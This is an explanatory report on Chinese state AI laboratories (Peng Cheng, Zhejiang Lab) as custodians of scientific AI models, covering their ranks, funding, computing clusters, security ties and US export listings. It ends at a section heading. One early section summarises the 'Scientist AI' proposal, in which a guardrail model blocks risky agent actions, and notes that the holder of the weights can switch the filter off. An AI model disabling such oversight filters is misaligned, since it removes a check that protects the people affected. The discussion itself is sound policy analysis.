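# Chinese state AI laboratories and US national laboratories as government custodians of scientific AI

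## What a state custodian does, and how China ranks its laboratories

Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen, Zhejiang Lab in Hangzhou and Shanghai AI Laboratory are among the state-run Chinese laboratories that build artificial intelligence (AI) models and the computing centres to train them. Their nearest American counterparts are the national laboratories of the US Department of Energy. Both groups work on scientific AI, meaning models that predict or explain natural phenomena, such as how a protein folds or how a new material behaves.

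Training a model produces a set of numbers called weights, and anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computers can run the model. A model's custodian is the body that holds its weights and decides who may use it, for what, and whether to release it. The custodian can be a company, a university or an arm of the state. When it is an arm of the state, we learn little from hearing that "the government" has the model, because a ministry, a mayor, a university and a contractor may each control part of the decision. Six questions help identify who controls which part.

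1. Who owns the laboratory? The owner can close it, merge it or replace its head. Ownership and daily control can come apart: the US government owns most of its energy laboratories and hires universities or companies to run them.
2. Who pays? A body that supplies the whole yearly budget can threaten to withhold it. A body that funds one project has a say in that project and perhaps little else.
3. Who directs the work? Whoever sets the priorities and picks the director may be neither the owner nor the main funder. In China this question takes in Party bodies such as the Central Science and Technology Commission, which, as Naughton et al. (2023) explain, the Communist Party created to oversee all science and technology policy.
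4. Where does the computing power come from? A laboratory with its own machines can train and run a model without asking anyone. If it borrows capacity, or buys chips that a foreign government can block, it needs somebody else's consent.
5. Who may use or copy the model? Using and copying are very different. When people send questions to a model on the custodian's computers, the custodian can keep a record, refuse a request or close an account. Once they download the weights, it has no way of calling the copies back.
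6. Who outside can check? Auditors, legislators, courts, journalists or foreign scientists may be in a position to test what the custodian says about its model. Sometimes nobody is.

### Why a model that only answers questions needs a custodian

Many fears about advanced AI concern agents, which plan and act on their own in pursuit of a goal. A model that only answers scientific questions might seem to need much less guarding, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has built a research programme on a version of that idea. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose a "Scientist AI" with two parts: a world model that generates theories to explain the data it receives, and an inference machine that uses those theories to answer questions. Each answer is a probability that some statement is true, given the question and its context. Both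 parts explicitly represent their own uncertainty.

The system is supposed to have no goals. Its designers would fix the training objective independently of anything that happens in the real world, so the system would gain nothing by influencing events. They would also let it make predictions about an imagined world in which it does not exist, which removes the problem of a forecast changing the outcome it predicts, as an election forecast might. Bengio and colleagues foresee three uses. Scientists could use it to speed up their research. Developers could use it as a guardrail that estimates the chance of harm from an agent's proposed action and blocks the action if the chance is too high. Researchers could use it to work out how to build even more capable systems safely.

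All this addresses the danger of a machine that acts against people for reasons of its own, but it does much less to prevent people from misusing the machine's answers. If a model predicts how toxic a molecule will be to human cells, a chemist looking for a drug can use the predictions to discard poisonous candidates, and someone looking for a weapon can use the same predictions to find them. Bengio and colleagues also expect the system to help design experiments and to become more accurate as its computing power grows. Either improvement would help a weapons programme as much as a hospital. They suggest a filter, a second copy of the system that would hold back an answer if its effects on the world went against ethical guidelines, but whoever holds the weights can run the model with the filter switched off. So the custodian still decides who may ask questions, and about what.

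The proposal cites a precedent for this in biology. Bengio and colleagues argue that the precautionary principle, already used to manage dual-use research (work with both peaceful and harmful applications), applies when a risk is extremely severe and its likelihood is unknown. Their argument concerns rogue agents, but the precedent arguably fits question-answering models better, since the hazard in dual-use biology often lies in the knowledge itself.

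Scientific AI is a broader term than Scientist AI. It covers any model built to predict or explain nature, whether or not its builders tried to keep it from having goals.

### The ranks of Chinese laboratories

In China the answers to the six questions depend a good deal on a laboratory's rank. *The PRC State & Defense Laboratory System*, by the US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute, ranks state-level laboratories highest, followed by provincial and ministerial ones, then municipal ones, then those of single universities and institutes. The state-level names are confusing in English because "national laboratory", "state key laboratory" and "national key laboratory" are three different titles.

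National laboratories hold the highest rank. The first, a synchrotron (a ring-shaped machine that produces intense X-rays) in Hefei, dates from 1984. There were four by 2000, all attached to large scientific machines and mostly devoted to high-energy and nuclear physics, according to *Researches on Construction System and Relevant Suggestions of Provincial Laboratories in China* (Song, Zhong and colleagues, 2023). In 2017, a plan from the science ministry and two other departments redefined a national laboratory more ambitiously, as a large, multidisciplinary base that embodies the will of the state and supports national security. The government would launch new laboratories one at a time, as each became ready.

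The number of these laboratories is hard to establish. *China's State Key Laboratory System* (Weinstein, Lee and colleagues, 2022), written for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, counts 20, including seven called national research centres. *Controlling the Innovation Chain* (Groenewegen-Lau and Laha, 2023), a study for the German think tank MERICS, also counts 20 but divides them into 14 laboratories and six centres. Ten of the laboratories on the CSET list come from a batch that the science ministry approved in 2006, but Weinstein and colleagues also report that only one laboratory from that batch, the marine science laboratory in Qingdao, existed by 2021. That would mean nine of the 20 were only planned. The list also omits Peng Cheng Laboratory.

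The newer national laboratories appear mostly in local documents. In its report for 2025, the Shanghai Science and Technology Commission mentions three in the city, along with two local bases of national laboratories. Wu and Wu wrote in *Research on the construction path of national laboratories* (2025) that China had only recently begun to build such laboratories in earnest and was still experimenting with how to govern them. They called for a national law to define the rights and duties of the sponsors, the managers and the laboratory as a legal entity. So there is probably no general legal rule yet on who owns and who directs a national laboratory, and one has to look at each laboratory separately.

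State key laboratories are smaller and far more numerous, and each normally keeps to one discipline. The title also dates from 1984. Usually an existing laboratory in a university, institute or company applies for it. If it succeeds, it receives steady yearly funding, subject to a review every five years. CSET's dataset lists 469 state key laboratories, of which the government runs 285 and enterprises run 184. The education ministry oversees 149 of the government-run laboratories, and the Chinese Academy of Sciences oversees 83. The 92 government-run laboratories for which Weinstein and colleagues found staff figures averaged 66 full-time employees. The education ministry, the academy and the science ministry together budgeted about $925 million for key laboratories and related facilities in 2019.

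The 469 laboratories are a sample. Chinese media gave a total of 515 for the end of 2019, and Groenewegen-Lau and Laha give 533, though their figures include laboratories that have since lost the title. The government missed its target of 700 by 2020.

The science ministry approves the 184 enterprise laboratories and helps assess them, but a company funds and staffs each one, appoints its director and runs it day to day. The state title of these laboratories therefore does not mean that the state has custody of what they make.

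Since 2022 the government has been replacing this programme with a new one, so CSET's figures describe the system just before the change. Members of the new programme are called national key laboratories. They rank below the national laboratories and are separate from them. To keep central support, a laboratory had to show how its work met national needs and solved problems in important technologies, and some were to lose that support. Wu and Xu (2025), in *Thoughts on the construction and operation management of national key laboratories*, report that the reorganisation is complete and has left the laboratories with narrower research topics and a wider range of host institutions. Around 500 have won approval, according to The Quantum Insider's *China Refocuses Hong Kong Labs on Quantum and National Priorities* (2025), citing the *South China Morning Post*. Beijing institutions lead 145 of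 them, the most of any city. The old English name survives in Hong Kong, where the university HKUST used "state key laboratories" when announcing those the ministry approved there in early 2025.

In 1991, the government started a parallel set of defence key laboratories for military research. China Aerospace Studies Institute's *China's Defense S&T Key Lab System* (2025) profiles 98 of them, up from 56 in the early 2023 edition. The increase reflects better searching and does not measure how many new laboratories China has opened.

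### Provincial laboratories and the new-type R&D institution

Below the state level, provincial laboratories are the most important rank for AI. By Song and colleagues' count, more than 20 provinces and province-level cities had planned or founded over 100 of them by September 2022. Anhui had 15, and Zhejiang, Guangdong, Hubei and Shandong had ten each. Zhejiang Lab was the first, in 2017.

That was also the year of the plan that redefined the national laboratories, and Song and colleagues see a direct connection. The central government had called new national laboratories an urgent task but had not decided where most of them would go. Richer provinces responded by building candidates, which official documents call a "reserve team" for national rank. Some provinces set numerical targets in their five-year plans. Hubei wanted one or two new national laboratories and two or three national-laboratory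 bases by 2025, and Henan wanted one laboratory, base or branch. Promotion is valuable because a 2022 revision of the law on scientific and technological progress calls for stable support for national laboratories. Building a candidate is also fairly low-risk, since a province whose candidate fails still has a laboratory that can work for its own industries.

Planned government funding ranges from 1.19 billion yuan for a laboratory in Taiyuan to 26 billion for Yongjiang Laboratory in Zhejiang province, according to figures Song and colleagues collected from official websites. Several other laboratories in Zhejiang were to receive 10 billion yuan over five years. Actual spending may differ from these announced sums.

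Several organisations usually set up a provincial laboratory together. The province makes the overall plan, a city draws up and submits a proposal, the province reviews it, and the city then funds and builds the laboratory. Universities most often supply the scientific core, but a research institute or company can do so. In Fujian, for example, the battery maker CATL hosts one laboratory. Tianjin's Haihe laboratories had 117 organisations in their first group of partners.

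Provinces hold such a mixture together with a legal form called the new-type R&D institution. An ordinary Chinese public institute has a place in the state hierarchy, with an administrative rank, a prescribed size and a quota of permanent posts. A new-type institution has none of these and is a legal person in its own right. It can hire people for a single project, share them with a university, and add contract income and private capital to its government funding. Shanghai alone had registered 36 by the time of its commission's 2025 report.

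In most provinces, a council makes each laboratory's major decisions, and a director manages its research and administration. The provincial governor or the mayor generally chairs the council. The director is generally a member of one of the national academies or another well-known expert. In terms of the six questions, this organizational form loosens control over staffing and spending but keeps direction close to the head of the local government.

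Ownership is less clear. Song and colleagues complain that the founding bodies and the laboratories have not settled their respective rights and duties, and that no national document gives specific guidance on provincial laboratories. They say the use of intellectual property also still needs work. If university staff trained a model in a city's building on a company's chips, we could not tell from the laboratory's legal form which of the three could stop the release of the weights. We would need the founding agreement, and perhaps some knowledge of who defers to whom.

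### Where the evidence comes from

Chinese government documents are the best source for budgets, titles and plans, but officials are describing their own programmes and seldom record a failure. The documents also go out of date. Weinstein and colleagues found no detailed public data on the state key laboratories after the science ministry's report for 2016. That report, which CSET has translated, lists 254 of them and seven pilot national laboratories. State media are useful to a sceptical reader mainly for names and dates. Beijing Daily's *145家全国重点实验室落户北京* (2026), the source of the Beijing figure above, describes how a disused glassworks became a research base, and quotes people who work there but no critics. Chinese academics are more open about problems, but they often stand to gain from the solutions they propose. Wu and Xu, for example, call for more investment in national key laboratories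 and work at one.

Western think tanks read the Chinese documents closely, but they write for governments that see China as a rival, and a figure can change meaning when it is repeated in testimony. Luong (2024), in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, said that AI "national champions" and conglomerates such as Huawei managed nearly 40 percent of the 469 state key laboratories. That percentage is the share of all enterprise laboratories in CSET's dataset, including those of a solar-panel maker and a car company. Advocacy reports choose their cases more selectively. CRSI (2026) combines profiles of selected Chinese laboratories with a chapter on "critical-risk" collaborations and recommendations for US policy, so its examples are a poor guide to what is typical.

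No kind of source makes up for what the Chinese state withholds. The Hoover Institution's *China Refocuses Its Science and Technology Ecosystem* lists "greater secrecy and obfuscation" among the features of China's current science policy. The China Aerospace Studies Institute began its directory of defence laboratories with a list apparently from a Chinese government website that has since been deleted. The institute found that university laboratories were the most open about their work and military laboratories the least. The 42 laboratories it added in 2025 had generally published less than the original 56.

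## Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen

Peng Cheng Laboratory builds some of China's largest AI computers, trains models on them, and studies communication networks and cybersecurity. "Pengcheng" is a nickname for Shenzhen, the city in Guangdong province where Huawei and Tencent have their headquarters.

The director is Gao Wen, a computer scientist known for his work on video compression. He held the post by 2019 and still held it in 2025, according to MERICS's *Peng Cheng Lab (鹏城实验室)*, a short profile of the laboratory. One of Gao's own projects is a new version of the "City Brain", software that uses sensor data to run city services. He wants it to need less computing power and to handle tasks that nobody has defined in advance. The laboratory also helps write technical standards and contributes to Chinese AI governance, for example on brain-computer interfaces. It is fairly open to foreign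 scientists. MERICS counts 556 AI papers that its researchers wrote with colleagues in Europe between 2017 and 2022.

### From provincial candidate to national laboratory

The laboratory started under another name, as the Shenzhen laboratory for "cyberspace science and technology". It was one of Guangdong's first four provincial laboratories, launched on 22 December 2017, when the province's Party secretary and governor handed over the plaques. 徐, 吴 and colleagues (2017) reported for a Guangdong news site that the governor presented the four as candidates for national rank and planned to launch more by 2020. The provincial Party committee and government led the programme, and the four host cities organised the laboratories.

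Peng Cheng Laboratory's main host was the Shenzhen campus of Harbin Institute of Technology. Its other partners included Tsinghua University, Peking University, three universities in Shenzhen and the city's national supercomputing centre. Huawei, Tencent, the telecoms firm ZTE and two state conglomerates also joined. One of the conglomerates, China Aerospace Science and Technology Corporation, makes rockets and missiles.

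The US government lists "Shenzhen Provincial Laboratory of Cyberspace Science and Technology" as an alias of Peng Cheng Laboratory, which links the 2017 launch to the present institution. Officials announced the project in the last days of 2017. MERICS dates the founding to 2018, when the Guangdong and Shenzhen governments set up Peng Cheng as a new-type R&D institution.

Peng Cheng was almost certainly a national laboratory by 2025, though it is unclear when it became one. The Shenzhen government's list of major projects for 2025 (深圳市人民政府, *深圳市2025年重大项目清单*) names "Pengcheng National Laboratory" (鹏城国家实验室) as the body responsible for the Cloud Brain, the laboratory's big computing facility. The 2026 list, from the city's planning commission (深圳市发展和改革委员会, *深圳市2026年重大项目清单*), uses the same name. Only the central government can approve a national laboratory, and a city would hardly use the title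 in two official lists without that approval. The American alias is provincial, but this proves little because aliases include names that a body no longer uses. CSET's 2022 list of national laboratories omits Peng Cheng, and Chinese newspapers use a name with no rank in it.

Peng Cheng can be both a national laboratory and a new-type institution because national rank and legal form are separate. Promotion to national rank should bring steadier funding. It may also bring more direction from Beijing, but the city documents contain nothing about this.

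The 2026 list names the laboratory alone as responsible for the Cloud Brain facility. For the building works, it also names a city company that develops the Guangming science district. The city's science bureau and the same company are responsible for upgrading Shenzhen's national supercomputing centre next door. Since the Cloud Brain is the laboratory's own project, the laboratory can probably train a model there without applying to another agency for time.

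### The money

Shenzhen's science and technology bureau, 深圳市科技创新局, has a 2026 budget of 9.92 billion yuan, up 12.2 percent from its initial 2025 budget. A little over half, 5.31 billion yuan, goes to laboratories and related platforms. The budget has no separate line for Peng Cheng.

The 5.31 billion funds basic research institutes, national, provincial and city key laboratories, a quantum science centre serving the Greater Bay Area around Hong Kong, and pilot plants where inventors can test a product before mass production. One stated purpose is to advance national and provincial laboratories together, which surely includes Peng Cheng, but the budget does not give each recipient's share. Another table is even less helpful because it classifies 99 percent of the bureau's spending as subsidies to enterprises, although much of the money is clearly for universities and laboratories.

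The bureau also notes that it withholds classified projects, as the rules require. This note appears under a table of goals for eight of the budget's eleven project lines. The table omits two funds for recruiting and rewarding scientists and the transfers from higher levels of government. Perhaps the secrecy concerns recruitment more than laboratories, though the document gives the sums for all three omitted lines elsewhere. The eleven lines add up exactly to the published project total of 9.86 billion yuan, so any secret spending must be within one of them or outside the published budget.

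Those transfers come to only 60 million yuan, 0.6 percent of the budget, and most of that is a general central fund for local science. If Beijing pays for Peng Cheng on a large scale, the money does not pass through this bureau. Some of the city's own money may also bypass it. The Cloud Brain is on the planning commission's list of major projects, which does not include funding amounts.

There is no official figure for what the laboratory costs. Its share of the bureau's laboratory line in 2026 must be less than 5.31 billion yuan, but that limit does not apply to its total funding from all sources.

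The budget shows more clearly what the city wants. The bureau's goals for 2026 include "landmark" results from national laboratory work in fields such as 6G, the next generation of mobile networks. The bureau also wants to win three "battles" in electronics and software, one of them to build up an industry around Chinese-made AI chips. A body of the city's Party committee coordinates the five-year science plan behind these goals. Since Peng Cheng's largest machines run on Huawei chips, city officials have an industrial reason to pay for them whether or not the models trained on them turn out well.

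### The Cloud Brain machines

The usual measure of such a machine's speed is the petaFLOPS, a million billion operations a second; a thousand petaFLOPS make an exaFLOPS. The figure means little without the precision, which is the number of bits the machine uses to store each number. Physicists simulating weather or explosions generally want 64 bits. AI training can use 16 or fewer, and the same chip is much faster at 16 bits than at 64. A rating for an AI computer therefore cannot be compared directly with one for a traditional supercomputer.

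The first Cloud Brain was a fairly small machine with Nvidia chips. Its successor, Cloud Brain II, came from Huawei. Shenzhen Daily's *Cloud Brain II to start computing test* (2020) describes its arrival that September at an industrial park in the west of the city, where the project took up about 3,000 square metres. The machine was an Atlas 900 cluster, which combines Huawei's Kunpeng general-purpose processors with its Ascend AI chips. The developers hoped to reach 1,000 petaFLOPS. Huawei rated the Ascend chip of the time at 0.256 petaFLOPS for 16-bit arithmetic, so the target corresponds to about 4,000 chips at that precision.

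Cloud Brain III is to be 16 times as fast as Cloud Brain II. In November 2023 Gao told a forum at Peking University that it would use a new Huawei chip, the Ascend 910C, and have up to 16,000 petaFLOPS, according to Caixin's *State-Backed Lab Picks Huawei Chip to Power Mega AI Computer in China* (2023). The laboratory expected it to be "probably" the largest AI computing platform in the world. By June 2026 the planned speed was the same, but companies elsewhere had since built much bigger machines. The news agency 财联社's *深圳“鹏城云脑Ⅲ”存储性能登全球榜首* (2026) wrote that the finished machine would be the largest single facility of its kind in China.

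That report does not specify the numerical precision for the 16,000 petaFLOPS figure. Analysts commonly estimate that a 910C delivers about 0.8 petaFLOPS at 16-bit precision. If both figures are for 16 bits, the machine would need about 20,000 chips. If the 16,000 petaFLOPS figure is for 8 bits, it would need about half as many. The laboratory may also have switched to a newer Ascend chip since 2023.

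At a conference in Shenzhen on 15 and 16 October 2026, the laboratory put 10,000 petaFLOPS into trial operation, five-eighths of the planned total, according to the infrastructure news site 睿思网's *鹏城云脑Ⅲ”10000P国产算力上线试运行* (2026). Construction will continue while the machine is in use. The machine is meant for training Chinese large models and for research on AI for science, and it will be one of the main nodes of China Computing Net, a planned national network of computing centres.

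Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Assuming that the chips' ratings are for 16-bit arithmetic and that they reach 40 percent of their rated speed, a reasonable result for a large training run, Cloud Brain II would need more than nine months for a run of that size. The part of Cloud Brain III now on trial would need about 29 days, and the finished machine about 18. Peng Cheng is moving from a machine on which training such a model was barely practical to one that could train several a year, if other users left it enough time.

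In June 2026, Cloud Brain III came first in the IO500, an international ranking presented at supercomputing conferences, with a score of 603,334. The IO500 measures how quickly a machine's storage reads and writes data. This matters for AI because a training run has to load enormous datasets and save its progress regularly, and slow storage leaves expensive chips idle. But a machine can lead the list without being especially fast at training, and outsiders still depend on the laboratory's announcements for Cloud Brain III's training speed.

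### The models, and who holds them

The best-known model from these machines is PanGu-alpha, a Chinese language model that Huawei, Peng Cheng and other partners presented in April 2021. It had up to 200 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up its weights. They trained it on 2,048 Ascend chips, about half of Cloud Brain II. OpenAI's GPT-3, then the most famous language model, had 175 billion parameters and had appeared less than a year before. Training PanGu-alpha showed that a Chinese team could build a model of that size on Chinese chips. Its developers released the weights of two smaller versions, with 2.6 billion and 13 billion parameters, but not those of the largest.

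Later in 2021, the laboratory and the search company Baidu presented a joint model with 260 billion parameters. The laboratory's own general language model, Pengcheng Mind, followed in 2023 with up to 200 billion parameters. No later model from Peng Cheng has received comparable attention, and models of this size no longer stand out as they did in 2021.

The laboratory's scientific work is less well known. In May 2023 it released the Nebula System, a research platform for astronomy and remote sensing (the study of the Earth from satellite and aircraft images). According to GDToday's *Peng Cheng Laboratory unveiled Peng Cheng · Nebula System* (2023), the platform runs on Cloud Brain II and is meant to support large international science projects. A dataset came out with it. Astronomers use it on the laboratory's own computers, so the laboratory controls access.

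For many other models, Peng Cheng seems to supply little more than the computer. MERICS reports that the Cloud Brain helped Huawei and Baidu train language models, and that the laboratory has since used it to run models such as DeepSeek's R1 on Chinese chips. DeepSeek, a private company, published R1's weights in January 2025, so Peng Cheng can decide who uses R1 on its own computers but not who uses other copies. Control of the Huawei and Baidu models depends on contracts that are not public. A company that rents time on a state computer would normally expect to keep the weights of the model it trains. In a joint project such as PanGu-alpha, both sides may have a copy, in which case either could run the model without the other, even if their agreement forbade it.

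Control over a computer gives the laboratory some power at the start of a model's development, because it can refuse to train something or put one project ahead of another.

### The national prize of July 2026

On 8 July 2026 the Cloud Brain won a first prize in the National Science and Technology Progress Award, one of China's highest honours for applied research. Peng Cheng was the lead institution, and its partners included Huawei, Peking University and Tsinghua. 熊 (2026) reported the award in *国产智算系统研制取得重大创新*, an article for Shenzhen's main official newspaper whose list of achievements reads like the project's own summary.

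According to that account, Cloud Brain II was the first very large AI computing system made entirely from Chinese technology, and the team also built its basic software. The design guided the construction of 25 computing centres, including those in Beijing and Wuhan, and became the dominant design for clusters of Chinese chips. The project helped Huawei sell Ascend chips on a large scale. Firms such as iFlytek and China Mobile have built more than ten clusters of at least 10,000 chips each, and total shipments have passed a million. More than half of China's home-grown large models are said to rely on it for training and use.

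The claims about hardware are the easiest to believe because they concern equipment that customers bought and installed, but it is hard to know how much credit Peng Cheng deserves. Huawei designs and sells the chips, and it would have looked for customers without the laboratory's help, particularly after the US cut off Chinese buyers from Nvidia's best products. The ten named clusters, with 10,000 chips each, also account for only a tenth of the million.

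The claim about half of all models is much weaker. 熊 names two examples, iFlytek's Spark and China Mobile's Jiutian, but does not list the models, give their total number or define "support". A company that uses one piece of the software on its own computers might count as supported. The claim does not mean that half of China's models were trained in Shenzhen or that Peng Cheng holds their weights.

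The article calls the system's data throughput and computing capacity "internationally leading" (国际领先), but its ability to spread one training run over many chips only "internationally advanced" (国际先进). In Chinese official assessments, the second phrase is a grade lower and means among the best but not the best. Training across many chips matters most for a frontier model, so by the project's own account, the system still had some catching up to do.

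### Military and security work

Peng Cheng runs a cyber range, a simulated computer network in which people practise attacking and defending without damaging real systems. MERICS calls it one of the most sophisticated in China. Fang Binxing was behind its creation. He is a computer scientist known as the father of the Great Firewall, which blocks foreign websites in China, and he has called for China to use AI to make cyberattacks more adaptable, secret and effective.

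MERICS adds that the People's Liberation Army "is believed" to use the range to practise offensive operations, but does not say who believes this or why. Fang's remarks make the claim more plausible, and MERICS does not present them as proof. The existence of the range doesn't settle the question, because defenders need somebody to play the attacker, and the same exercise trains both. Showing military use would require more direct evidence, such as a contract, an exercise report or the names of military participants.

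MERICS's figure of about 410 scientists needs similar care, because it counts people who work in disciplines designated as "frontier and strategic", not people who work on military projects. MERICS infers from the designation that their work is likely to aid military-civil fusion, the policy of sharing technology between civilian and military bodies. Some of the examples are close to military needs, such as research on AI and networks for future aerospace and unmanned systems. The relevance of others depends on how the results are used. Work on generating media, for example, could serve an influence campaign or a film studio. The same is true of Gao's City Brain, which MERICS includes because Chinese authorities use smart-city systems for mass surveillance, and a more efficient system would make surveillance cheaper, whatever its designer intended.

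The founding partners are better documented. One was a missile maker, so the laboratory was plainly meant to involve military industry from the beginning. The main host, Harbin Institute of Technology, has long worked for the defence sector, and the US put it on the Entity List in 2020. The launch report could not have covered what either partner later did at Peng Cheng.

### The Entity List decision

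The laboratory has been on the US Entity List since 6 January 2025. The Commerce Department chairs the committee that decides which organisations to list, and the other members are the departments of State, Defense, Energy and, where appropriate, the Treasury. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to the Entity List* (2025), the committee must have reasonable cause to believe, based on specific facts, that an organisation has been involved in activities against US national security or foreign policy, or poses a significant risk of being involved in them. The government does not have to warn the organisation or ask for public comment before listing it.

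A majority of the committee can add a name to the list, but removing one takes a unanimous vote, so any single department on the committee can keep a laboratory listed indefinitely.

Anyone who wants to send a listed laboratory goods, software or technology covered by US export rules must first obtain a licence. For Peng Cheng, this applies to every such item, including those sent from a third country or by another organisation inside China. Officials review applications under a "presumption of denial", which means they refuse unless the applicant persuades them otherwise. Goods already on their way on 6 January could still arrive under the old terms until early February. Listing does not freeze a laboratory's money or forbid all contact with it. Published research generally falls outside these rules, and European scientists can keep writing papers with the laboratory if their own governments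 and universities allow it.

The rule added 13 organisations, 11 of them Chinese. The committee gave the same explanation for adding seven of them, including Peng Cheng. It found that all seven had acquired or tried to acquire American items to support China's military modernisation, and that they had "demonstrable ties to activities of concern". These activities included developing hypersonic weapons, modelling vehicles in hypersonic flight, using special software to model the design of weapons and the damage they do, and otherwise supporting military-civil fusion.

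The committee does not say which of the seven did what. Four of the others are optics institutes or companies, and a fifth makes electronics. Peng Cheng may have worked on hypersonic flight, or it may be listed only under the broader phrase. Simulating such flight usually requires 64-bit arithmetic, for which Ascend chips are poorly suited, although AI models can now approximate some of these calculations. The committee was more specific elsewhere in the same rule, stating that one company in Chengdu had supplied the Chinese military with precision-guided missiles and satellite communication systems.

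The sixth is Ji Hua Laboratory in Foshan, whose aliases include "Guangdong Provincial Laboratory of Advanced Manufacturing Science and Technology". Like Peng Cheng, it was one of the four laboratories that Guangdong launched on the same day in December 2017 as its first candidates for national rank. Seven years later, both appeared in the same paragraph of a US export rule. Peng Cheng's entry also includes an address in Harbin, the home city of its original host university, some 2,800 kilometres from Shenzhen.

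The US has also listed other Chinese national laboratories. In May 2024 it listed the Hefei National Laboratory for Quantum Information Science, along with a group of quantum institutes and companies. It again gave one reason for the whole group, which was that they had sought American items to advance China's quantum technology, which has military applications (Federal Register, 2024).

US officials judged that Peng Cheng was helping China's military modernisation and had bought, or tried to buy, American items for that purpose. The evidence they used is not public. They may have good intelligence that they cannot publish, and the legal standard requires specific facts, but outsiders have to take the finding on trust. MERICS's profile of Peng Cheng cites the listing, so it does not independently confirm the finding.

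The listing probably had little practical effect on the Cloud Brain. Broader US controls had already stopped sales of the most advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, and Gao had chosen Huawei's processor for Cloud Brain III more than a year before the listing. Peng Cheng can still lose access to American instruments, software and components. It now depends on Huawei, which has been on the Entity List since 2019, for the chips that determine how large a model it can train.

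## Zhejiang Lab in Hangzhou

Zhejiang Lab builds AI models for scientists, a computing cluster to train them on, and a network of satellites that run models in orbit. It was the first of China's provincial laboratories and opened in September 2017, three months before Guangdong launched Peng Cheng. It is in Hangzhou, the capital of Zhejiang province, where the internet company Alibaba has its headquarters. The lab's Chinese name, 之江实验室, comes from an old name for the city's river, and the lab appears in some English reports as Zhijiang Laboratory.

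### Three founders, one of them a company

The province created the laboratory on 21 August 2017 with a three-page notice, 浙江省人民政府's *关于成立之江实验室的通知* (2017). The laboratory was to be a new-type R&D institution with mixed ownership, which in China usually means that state and private investors own an organisation jointly. The provincial government, Zhejiang University and Alibaba would fund it. The university and the company would be its two "cores", which other universities, state conglomerates and private firms could join. A director would run the laboratory under a council.

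The notice states three times that the main aim is to win approval as a national laboratory for "network information". The province chose research topics to match, including AI, future networks and information security, and told the laboratory to aim at fields where Beijing was planning national laboratories. The notice does not specify how much each founder would pay, what share each would own, how the council seats would be divided or who would own the results. Dou (2017), in *Alibaba, Zhejiang Government and Local University Open Scientific Research Lab*, reported that Alibaba and the university were expected to attract researchers and partners, which costs less than funding a laboratory.

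Alibaba has since dropped out of descriptions of the laboratory. In a recruitment notice for 2020, Zhejiang Lab still named all three founders and called itself China's first mixed-ownership public institution directly under a provincial government, but the only funding it mentioned was the province's. China Daily's *Zhejiang to build four major labs* (2020) also named all three. By July 2023, Yicai Global described the laboratory as "sponsored" by the province and "co-organized" by the university. State media wrote about the laboratory at length in 2026 without mentioning Alibaba as a funder or a partner.

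Perhaps Alibaba withdrew, or perhaps it never put in much and journalists stopped repeating the earlier description. No announcement of a withdrawal came with the change. The lab's current description, a "non-profit new-type R&D institution", doesn't show which is true, because a non-profit can have a private founder. But Alibaba could not expect a dividend from a non-profit, so its return would have to take other forms, such as early knowledge of the research or the goodwill of the province where it has its headquarters.

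The council's membership is just as unclear. Song and colleagues found that the governor or a mayor chairs the council in most provincial laboratories, and Zhejiang Lab may well follow this pattern. But the 2026 accounts name only a director, Wang Jian, and a Party secretary, Tong Guili, and no council members.

Zhejiang Lab appears not to have become a national laboratory. In November 2026 Tong was still talking about building a "national strategic" force in science, a vaguer status that is easier to attain. In 2020 the province had told Zhejiang Lab to found a separate provincial laboratory for intelligent science and technology, one of four new provincial laboratories, according to China Daily. A model built at Zhejiang Lab could therefore come from the provincial laboratory within it.

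### Wang Jian and the "second start-up"

The provincial government named Wang director on 18 July 2023. He had founded Alibaba's cloud-computing business in 2009, after working as an executive at Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing. Zhejiang Lab had 2,200 staff when he took over, according to Yicai Global. His career links it to Alibaba, but his appointment by the province suggests that the government has some control over the laboratory's work.

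A reorganisation began the same month. According to *改革进行时丨之江实验室的“二次创业”* (江, 2026), an admiring article in the science ministry's newspaper, the laboratory had been divided into 32 research centres, each with its own projects, money and staff. Managers could not assemble a team across them for a large task. The new leadership replaced them with eight centres and told the whole laboratory to concentrate on "intelligent computing" and its use in science.

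Zhejiang Lab set up four task headquarters above its ordinary research, for the computing cluster, the data hub, the scientific models and the satellites. Each has two chiefs. *活力中国调研行丨浙江* (都 et al., 2026) explains that the technical chief divides up the engineering and puts the pieces back together, while the administrative chief finds people and money and deals with outsiders. China's missile and space programmes have long used such paired chiefs. The laboratory also says that its headquarters "fight" and its centres "build", which echoes the army's 2016 reorganisation. Civilian managers in China borrow such language freely, so it reflects management style and is very weak evidence of military work.

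The change matters for custody because it took power away from individual professors. Under the old system, the scientist who led a project controlled most of what went into a model. Now a headquarters brings together the staff, data and machines, and the headquarters' chiefs and the laboratory's leaders probably decide whether to release a model.

The laboratory had trouble hiring people who could train large models. Its head of personnel told 江 that the best earned ten million yuan a year at big companies and that a laboratory could not outbid them. So in March 2024 it started "seed classes", in which young scientists leave their usual jobs for 45 days to six months to train one model together. Applicants needed only basic programming skills and some experience of using a large model. By November 2026 there had been 35 classes with more than 1,600 participants. The first classes were for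 the laboratory's own staff, but companies, universities and unnamed central ministries later sent people too, who return knowing how to build a model whether or not they take a copy of the weights.

### Staff with two employers

Much of the laboratory's expertise comes from Zhejiang University through shared posts. The university's *浙江大学—之江实验室人员互聘人事管理办法（试行）* (2019) allows a professor to move to the laboratory full time for up to three years, with extensions in some cases, or to keep working mainly at the university and spend one to three months a year at the laboratory. The laboratory's own researchers can take part-time university posts on similar terms.

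A professor's university and Zhejiang Lab must both agree before the professor can work at the laboratory. The application goes to the professor's department and the laboratory, then to the university's research office, a special working group and finally the university leadership. For a full-time secondment, the laboratory pays the university the entire cost in advance, sets the work and judges the results. The two institutions jointly set and judge the work of part-time staff.

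Seconded professors still have obligations to the university and may not leak its secrets or infringe its intellectual property. Authorship credit depends on the agreement for each project. So the university might have a claim on a model that a seconded professor helped to train. Under the rules, professors with access to secrets are also subject to separate national and university regulations, which suggests that the university thought some of them might want to be seconded.

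### The province's money

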